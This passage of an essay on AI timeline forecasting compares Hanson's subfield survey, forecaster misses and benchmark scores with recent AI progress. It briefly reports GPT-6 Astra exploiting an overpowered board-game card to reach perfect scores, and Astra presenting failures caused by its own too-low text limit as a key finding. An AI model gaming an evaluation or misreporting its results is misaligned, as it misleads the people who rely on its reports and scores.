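| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
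| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both tests in the table, but he still predicted far too little progress. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. He also hadn't realised that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent. Someone who expects a fixed number of points each year will greatly underestimate the gains once the score leaves the bottom of the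 scale.

Todd's numbers are good evidence that forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve at things like mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence about human-level AI. The misses aren't independent, because most of them happened for the same reason, which is that the faster trend continued. Companies also train their models heavily on work that resembles these tests. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP and employment by now, and this was the question closest to Hanson's yardstick.

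Correcting today's forecasts for the same bias could count one surprise twice. In August 2025 Todd expected a near-perfect FrontierMath score to take about five years, and it took about one. Dividing the 2026 panel's wait of 24 years by the same factor would move its date from 2050 to the early 2030s, but the panel had already seen much of this progress when it made its forecast. Todd says he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

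### The dates people give now

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, about 2022 | Human-level AI | About 2150 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it comes this century | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 |

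The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date than its experts, although Todd found that superforecasters had been slower to expect progress on tests. So people who underestimate AI progress over the next year don't necessarily expect a longer wait for the final milestone.

Kokotajlo's forecast comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and had been late 2029 only three months earlier. It covers only software engineering, so it could be right even if AI did not affect most of the panel's occupations.

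People who expect a longer wait now tend to accept how fast AI has improved. The philosopher Dan Williams does so in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), which argues for what he calls responsible scepticism. He starts from the principle that "Crazy things rarely happen." He therefore thinks we need extraordinary evidence for predictions that, within a few years, AI will automate its own development, far surpass human beings and transform the world faster than anything before it.

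The principle is sound, but it applies best to the combined claim that human-level AI will arrive, quickly become superhuman and soon transform the economy. Human-level AI could arrive without quickly becoming superhuman, and it could become superhuman without transforming the economy for a decade or two. Moll and Imas expect something like this. A forecaster who finds the transformation very unlikely should therefore give human-level AI a higher chance than the transformation. Williams concedes that no sceptical argument he knows of is conclusive, and that the best ones dispute only the speed and scale of the change.

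AI's remaining failures give more specific reasons for doubt. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) mentions findings that AI failed at over 95 percent of remote freelance projects. Wiblin warns against reading too much into the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. He attributes to METR a rule of thumb that AI always succeeds at about a third of such tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest, so trying again helps only with the middle group. METR also measures task length by timing people who are new to the code, and a worker who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth as long.

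### One name for many methods

In the 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo complained that people had stretched the term to cover almost anything. Kahneman's research and the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments gave people good reason to check how often similar things had happened before. Others then used the name and its prestige for methods that this research hadn't tested. Kokotajlo advised dropping the term and naming the method instead.

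Most of the methods on his list turn up in the debate about AI timelines:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Counting how similar cases turned out | Hanson's earlier booms |
| Extending a trend | AI's share of pay, or the scores of the best models |
| Correcting for a known bias | Allowing up to three times as long as company leaders say |
| Trusting a group's judgement | The 2026 panel's median |
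| Distrusting whatever sounds strange | Williams's principle that crazy things rarely happen |

I think Kokotajlo is right about this. Kahneman's curriculum story supports only the first row, and even there it is a poor comparison, because Fox knew of many finished textbooks and we know of no finished human-level AI. Hanson's survey belongs in the second row.

The choice of cases can also determine the conclusion in advance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. Anyone who accepts their comparison will expect AI to spread over decades. According to *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026), the two groups have continued to disagree widely even when paid to find common ground, perhaps because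 they start from different beliefs about how the world usually changes.

Kokotajlo has had some success with what Kahneman would call an inside view. In 2021 he wrote a story about AI up to 2026 by guessing what would happen in the first year, then what would follow from that in the next, and so on. He says in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that the method worked better than he had expected. For example, he correctly predicted training runs costing over $100 million by 2023. His later scenario *AI 2027* was too fast, but Todd says events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. That is an impressive record for one forecaster, though people notice a scenario like this because it turned out well, and they forget the many-year forecasts that failed.

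### How to tell if the pattern has changed

Hanson's condition is that AI research must continue with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. Taken literally, it failed long ago, since most researchers now use tools that hardly existed in 2012. Hanson presumably means to rule out only changes big enough to affect the pace of progress, and he needs some way of recognising them.

*This time is always different* warns that most big changes are unprecedented on some measure. The warning concerns whether AI is unusually dangerous, but it applies equally to dates, since anyone looking for a way in which this boom is special will find one. Choosing the measure first is more convincing, and Hanson did that with AI's share of pay. His threshold is a high share, which AI would reach very late. Growth in that share is an earlier sign, and by 2026 it no longer matched his description. That change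 is better evidence on his question of whether "now is different" than another demo would be.

Repeating the Scholl and Hanson study with data from after 2019 would be a more direct test. If the same job features still predicted which jobs were most automated, AI would look like more of the usual automation. If they no longer did, and jobs with quite different features were being automated, that would be the revolution Scholl and Hanson looked for and didn't find.

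Failed forecasts are evidence too. Williams reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at only 2.3 percent. AI reached it that July. Suppose you had given a 10 percent chance that AI had entered a faster period, in which the gold medal was an even bet, and otherwise agreed with the superforecasters. Afterwards, you should have put the chance of the faster period at

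(0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.023) = 71 percent

A single surprise can therefore greatly change a forecast that assumed things would continue as before. But the faster period in this example is in competition mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. A forecaster could accept that mathematics and programming have entered a new period and still expect ordinary progress in managing people or running a shop. That distinction would be much harder to maintain if AI started completing most freelance projects, including those that only a customer can judge.

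## What has happened in the surveyed subfields since 2012

Hanson's first answers are now fourteen years old, so we can compare them with what has happened since. A subfield that covered 5 percent of the distance to human level between 1992 and 2012 moved 0.25 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would have covered another 3.5 points by 2026.

Nobody can check a number like that exactly, because the distance has no unit and a researcher couldn't tell 3.5 points from 2 or 7. But a much bigger error should be obvious. If machines have covered at least half of the distance that remained in 2012, on the problems the subfield was working on at the time, the projection was wrong. For a subfield at 5 percent, half the remaining distance is about 48 points, nearly fourteen times as far as the straight line implies, and the lack of a unit can't explain a gap that large. If machines still fail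 at almost everything they failed at in 2012, the projection has held up. A result in between wouldn't settle much.

Melanie Mitchell may have been right that analogical reasoning came 5 percent of the way to human level between 1992 and 2012, even if progress since then has refuted the projection based on her estimate. The projection also depended on Hanson's assumption that the pace would continue.

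### A review of the oldest answers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried something like this in a comment on Jotto999's post on the forum LessWrong, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). He went through six of the oldest answers about ten years after they were given. The third column shows what progress at a constant speed would have added by 2026.

| Subfield | Original answer | Further distance by 2026 at that speed | Christiano's verdict |
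|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 5% | 3.5 points | Models had nearly solved the subfield's standard puzzles |
| Knowledge representation | 10% | 7 points | None, because he didn't know what the term meant |
| Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Under 0.7 points | Probably far more than 5 points in ten years |
| Natural language processing | 20% | 13 points | Much more than 20 points in ten years |
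| Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Under 0.6 points | Very hard to argue for less than 10 points in ten years |
| Early vision | 5% | 3 points | Close to human level or past it, if the answer was about machines |

Christiano thought that many of the short-term predictions were "basically falsified now" and that the same people would give much higher percentages if asked again.

He was hardly neutral, since he had objected to these estimates about five years earlier. His evidence was also thin. He admitted that he didn't know how to measure progress in computer-assisted training, and for grasping he gave only an impression. But he worked from a list that Hanson had drawn up years before, so he couldn't pick the subfields that had done well. His verdicts on training and grasping are so far from the straight line that he could be wrong by a factor of five about either and still be right that the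 line failed.

Another user in Jotto999's thread, Zack M. Davis, pointed to a prediction by Hanson that is relevant to knowledge representation, the one subfield Christiano skipped. Hanson had expected AI that could use Cyc, a hand-written database of common-sense facts, to be feasible well before AI that could use ordinary human writing. Language models instead learned from ordinary writing without needing Cyc.

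Cyc is close to what people meant by knowledge representation in 1992, but researchers have since found another way to do the job. Even if Murray Shanahan's answer was right and the subfield has kept progressing at the same rate, its progress could be irrelevant to how soon human-level AI will arrive. A survey of subfields as people conceived them twenty years earlier avoids one kind of bias, but it will include some approaches that turn out to be unnecessary.

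Davis also warned that judging in hindsight which side of a debate was less surprised by events is too subjective to count as a forecasting record. The warning applies to this whole exercise, though less so where there are test scores.

### Analogies

Mitchell's early research used puzzles about strings of letters, such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?" Christiano gave ten of these puzzles, chosen at random, to the OpenAI model available at the time, which got nine right. It answered zb to the one it missed, "If a changes to ab, what does z change to?" Christiano presumed that the intended answer was zy, since no letter follows z and the pattern has to run backwards.

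Hanson wanted people to judge a subfield as they had conceived it twenty years earlier, and these puzzles were central to Mitchell's work then. By that rule, nine out of ten is strong evidence against a gain of only 3.5 points.

In 2024 Mitchell and Martha Lewis reported giving people and three of OpenAI's models letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. People still did well, but the models did much worse. A model that has learned the ordinary alphabet from millions of documents can solve the standard puzzles without being able to apply the same idea to an unfamiliar sequence. If that ability was the goal, the models were further from it than Christiano's ten puzzles suggested.

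Those models are now several generations old. ARC-AGI-3, a more recent test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, scores how well a model works through new environments over many steps. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts by the two leading models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9 percent for the company's next flagship model.

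The rise in scores over a few months is a poor measure of how much Astra improved on its predecessors. According to the software company MindStudio, OpenAI ran Astra with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison had worked under less favourable conditions. ChatGPT users normally get that feature, so the score may describe Astra fairly, but nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the adapter without giving it to the older models as well. ARC Prize called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning, but cautioned that it didn't prove general intelligence.

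A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't guarantee a high score on the shuffled-alphabet test, or vice versa. Still, only a very demanding definition of analogical reasoning would keep the gain since 2012 anywhere near 3.5 points.

### Language and translation

Straight-line extrapolation fails most clearly for language. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues scored models on abilities that psychologists measure in people, using a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 got 6 of the 10 points for reading and writing, and GPT-5 got all 10.

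In 2013, Claire Cardie said her field had come 20 percent of the way to human level in twenty years. At constant speed, it would have reached human level in language in 2093. If she meant human level in the sense above, the other 80 percent took about twelve years, at an average speed nearly seven times what she had seen. For that to happen under the earlier formula for accelerating progress, the speed would have had to double about every five and a half years, which is faster than the fastest case in the earlier table.

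Cardie may well have meant something harder. A model can get full marks in reading and writing for comprehension, clear prose and correct English without being a good novelist. The score also leaves out translation, one of the two tasks that Peter Norvig said had gone from unusable to usable by 2014. A model that reads English perfectly could still mistranslate a contract from Hungarian, and a translation score would have to cover hundreds of language pairs, many with little training text. Norvig's other task, speech recognition, falls under speech and sound, where GPT-4 got no points and GPT-5 got 6 out of 10.

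### Teaching, video and grasping

Wendy Hall's answer for computer-assisted training implied a gain of less than 0.7 points by 2026. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a task close to her subfield. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course, with 6,000 pages of reading, that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, and to make it enjoyable.

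Fable built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list, read Auden's published criticism to annotate the poems, and had other agents check the facts. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the first attempt to fix it was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable corrected each problem within minutes of being told about it, but didn't detect any of them itself.

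No program in 2013 could have made any of these versions, so a gain of less than one point isn't believable. But they don't show whether the course teaches anybody about poetry. A good teacher notices when the class is bored, and Mollick had to do that part himself. Measuring the remaining distance would require comparing how much students learn from the machine and from a human teacher.

Video is harder to score. Judges found 27 percent of the sentences from the 2012 program that Hanson admired to be true, but Hanson gives no such figure for sentences written by people, so a new model's score on the same clips wouldn't show how close it was to human level. The nearest later figure is for visual processing as a whole, where Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points out of 10 and GPT-5 four. That category includes describing short clips, but also spotting what is wrong with an image, making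 pictures and reasoning about space. A rise of four points in under three years is again much faster than a few points in fourteen years, though it leaves GPT-5 well short of a person.

The best-known attempts to score AI as a whole don't give even a rough figure for robotic grasping. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure only cognitive ability. Mollick's definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. Christiano thought that robots might be at roughly human level in simulation, but simulations don't accurately reproduce how real objects slip, for example when they are wet.

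So nothing here refutes Aaron Dollar's estimate of less than 1 percent progress in twenty years, or a linear extrapolation from it, though he also reported that progress had sped up. ESPAI's definition of human-level AI includes manual work, so grasping matters under that definition, but a forecaster who cares only about office work can ignore it.

### Scores for the whole distance

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to measure what Hanson had asked researchers to estimate, the share of the distance that AI has covered. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. They used it to define ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total score, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

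This has an advantage over asking researchers. The theory is older than the argument about AGI, so nobody could have chosen the domains to suit a particular model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, credits the definition for this, because a system can't pass by doing well on only a few favourable abilities. It also finds an important gap, because the definition doesn't specify whether a model has to use an ability on its own initiative or only when prompted.

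The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and its release of GPT-5 in August 2025. If it kept rising at that pace, it would gain the other 43 points in about 42 months and reach 100 percent in early 2029.

Extrapolating from the same scores in other ways gives quite different dates. GPT-5 closed about 41 percent of the gap that GPT-4 had left. If every 29 months closes the same share of what remains, the score passes 95 percent in 2035 but never quite reaches 100. Hanson's approach looks back twenty years instead. If a computer in 2005 would have scored roughly zero, AI covered 57 percent of the distance by 2025, and at that rate it would cover the rest in another 15 years, by 2040.

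Extending each domain separately makes the trouble more obvious:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Reaches 10 on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Already there |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Already there |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | August 2026 |
| Hearing and sound | 0 | 6 | Early 2027 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Early 2028 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Early 2029 |
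| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Late 2032 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Never |

If the last three domains never improve, the total stops at 77 percent. A forecaster can therefore get 2029, 2035, 2040 or never from the same pair of scores. These lines depend on two models released 29 months apart, whereas Hanson's respondents had watched their subfields for twenty years. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only those two models, although OpenAI and its rivals had released much stronger ones by then.

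The score has the same units problem as Hanson's percentages, since the ten domains count equally only because Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight them that way. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on storing memories. Its speed alone earns 9 points towards AGI, but Reynolds doubts that a system should be called generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to the plain average and proposes a measure that accounts for how even the abilities are. (It gives GPT-5's score as 58 percent, but the ten domain scores add up to 57.) The harshest version would multiply the ten scores together, which gives GPT-5 a score of zero.

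Extrapolating in a straight line is also least useful when the score is zero. Somebody might find a way for models to keep learning after training, and the memory score could then go from zero to full marks in a single release. It could also stay at zero for decades, and two past scores of zero don't help a forecaster choose between these outcomes.

In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that leading models showed no improvement with practice across 30 games of Earthborne Rangers, a board game, and scored far below expert human players. A person would almost certainly improve over that many games. By October, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, but it did this by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Finding the card was clever, but it doesn't show that Astra learns from practice.

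### Famous proofs and ordinary work

GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, because the scale stops at what a well-educated adult knows, from arithmetic to calculus. AI has since gone far beyond that level. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008, and that it had the proof by the third day.

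OpenAI's AI has also produced a proof for part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The written version is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI had not yet released it.

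None of Hanson's respondents worked on mathematical proof, so these results don't test any of the answers directly. But they do bear on Thore Husfeldt's subfield, explanations that people can understand, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct without giving anybody a sense of why the result is true. Husfeldt thought his subfield had come less than half a percent of the way. Language models now routinely explain things to people, so it has surely moved by more than the 0.2 points that constant speed implies. Still, AI seems to have improved faster at being right than at being understandable.

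The models' record on everyday office work is surprisingly poor compared with these proofs. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents some of his regular tasks. They failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. A larger experiment followed in October 2026. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

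Hong and colleagues rightly warn against reading this as 65 percent of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. A human employee who handed in the same work would have had to revise every task.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A research assistant might easily set the limit too low, but would probably have wondered why so many answers were blank.

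Newer models still fell short of the standard when Hong reported on them in November, and they had similar weaknesses. They relied on their first attempts, had trouble identifying the key findings, and rated their own output above better work by people. Mollick had seen much the same with the Auden course, where Fable could fix a problem as soon as he pointed it out but never found one itself. In mathematics, Lean checks each proof and rejects the wrong ones, so a model can try a thousand and discard the failures. No comparable checker can reject a cluttered chart or a dull lesson, so the model has to judge its own work, which seems to be one of its weakest skills.

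The two rounds, reported forty days apart, also show the risk of extrapolating from short trends. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent in November, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent, 17 points more than Fable 5.1. If these trends continued in a straight line, Anthropic's models would meet the standard on 29 December 2026 and OpenAI's would never meet it.

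Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping it makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but if they keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will understate progress, just as a repeat of Hanson's survey would if it left out the subfields that had reached human level.

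### Can subfields fall while human level stays distant?

Someone who still expects a long wait could accept nearly all of this. They might reply that AI has quickly become good at language and mathematics, but that human-level AI has to do everything, including work that nobody thought to list as a subfield.

This fits Hanson's view, given in his interview with AI Impacts, that most of an insect's intelligence lies in doing many small things robustly in a complicated environment. A beetle that walks well but can't right itself after a fall won't survive long. Hanson thought AI researchers might still argue that they could already reproduce an insect's core functions.

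Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, then read public agendas from 201 local governments to build a service telling equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick, who assesses business plans for a living, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced it. But he stopped before the launch because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them something good in return. He suspects that a few hours of human work a week would fix this. That isn't much, but an AI at human level would need almost no such help.

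I think the reply is right about the present, because it explains how AI can prove famous conjectures while no model meets Epoch AI's standard for its staff. But it is an awkward defence of Hanson's survey, because it breaks the link between the survey and the date of human-level AI. Hanson asked about subfields because he thought their progress showed how far AI as a whole had to go. If language can cover 80 percent of its distance in twelve years while human-level AI remains centuries away, then Cardie's 20 percent in 2013 wasn't much of a guide either. Anyone who uses this defence needs another reason to think that the rest will take centuries.

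The best candidate explanation is that many small problems remain, each of which takes work. Some of the failures in Epoch AI's test look like this. Setting a sensible limit on text and leaving clutter out of a chart are separate skills, and fixing one wouldn't obviously fix the other. But noticing that something has gone wrong would help with both, and with the Auden course. If one improvement in self-checking would remove dozens of failures, the list of remaining problems is much shorter than it looks. Nobody has shown whether the failures need separate fixes or share one. So far, though, the list has been getting shorter over months, which is hard to reconcile with a wait of centuries unless the hardest problems haven't been found yet.

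The other option is to keep the survey and wait for the slowest subfield, which may now be grasping. That keeps Hanson's method consistent, but the whole forecast then depends on Dollar's "less than 1 percent", which is too vague to extrapolate and is one of the few figures that nobody has properly checked.

Asking the original respondents again would help more than further argument about definitions. Cardie, Mitchell and Dollar could each estimate how far machines have come since their first answers, as a share of the distance that remained then. If Cardie said 90 percent and Dollar said 2 percent, the straight-line extrapolation would have failed badly for language and roughly held for robot hands. A forecaster would still have to decide how much human-level AI depends on hands.
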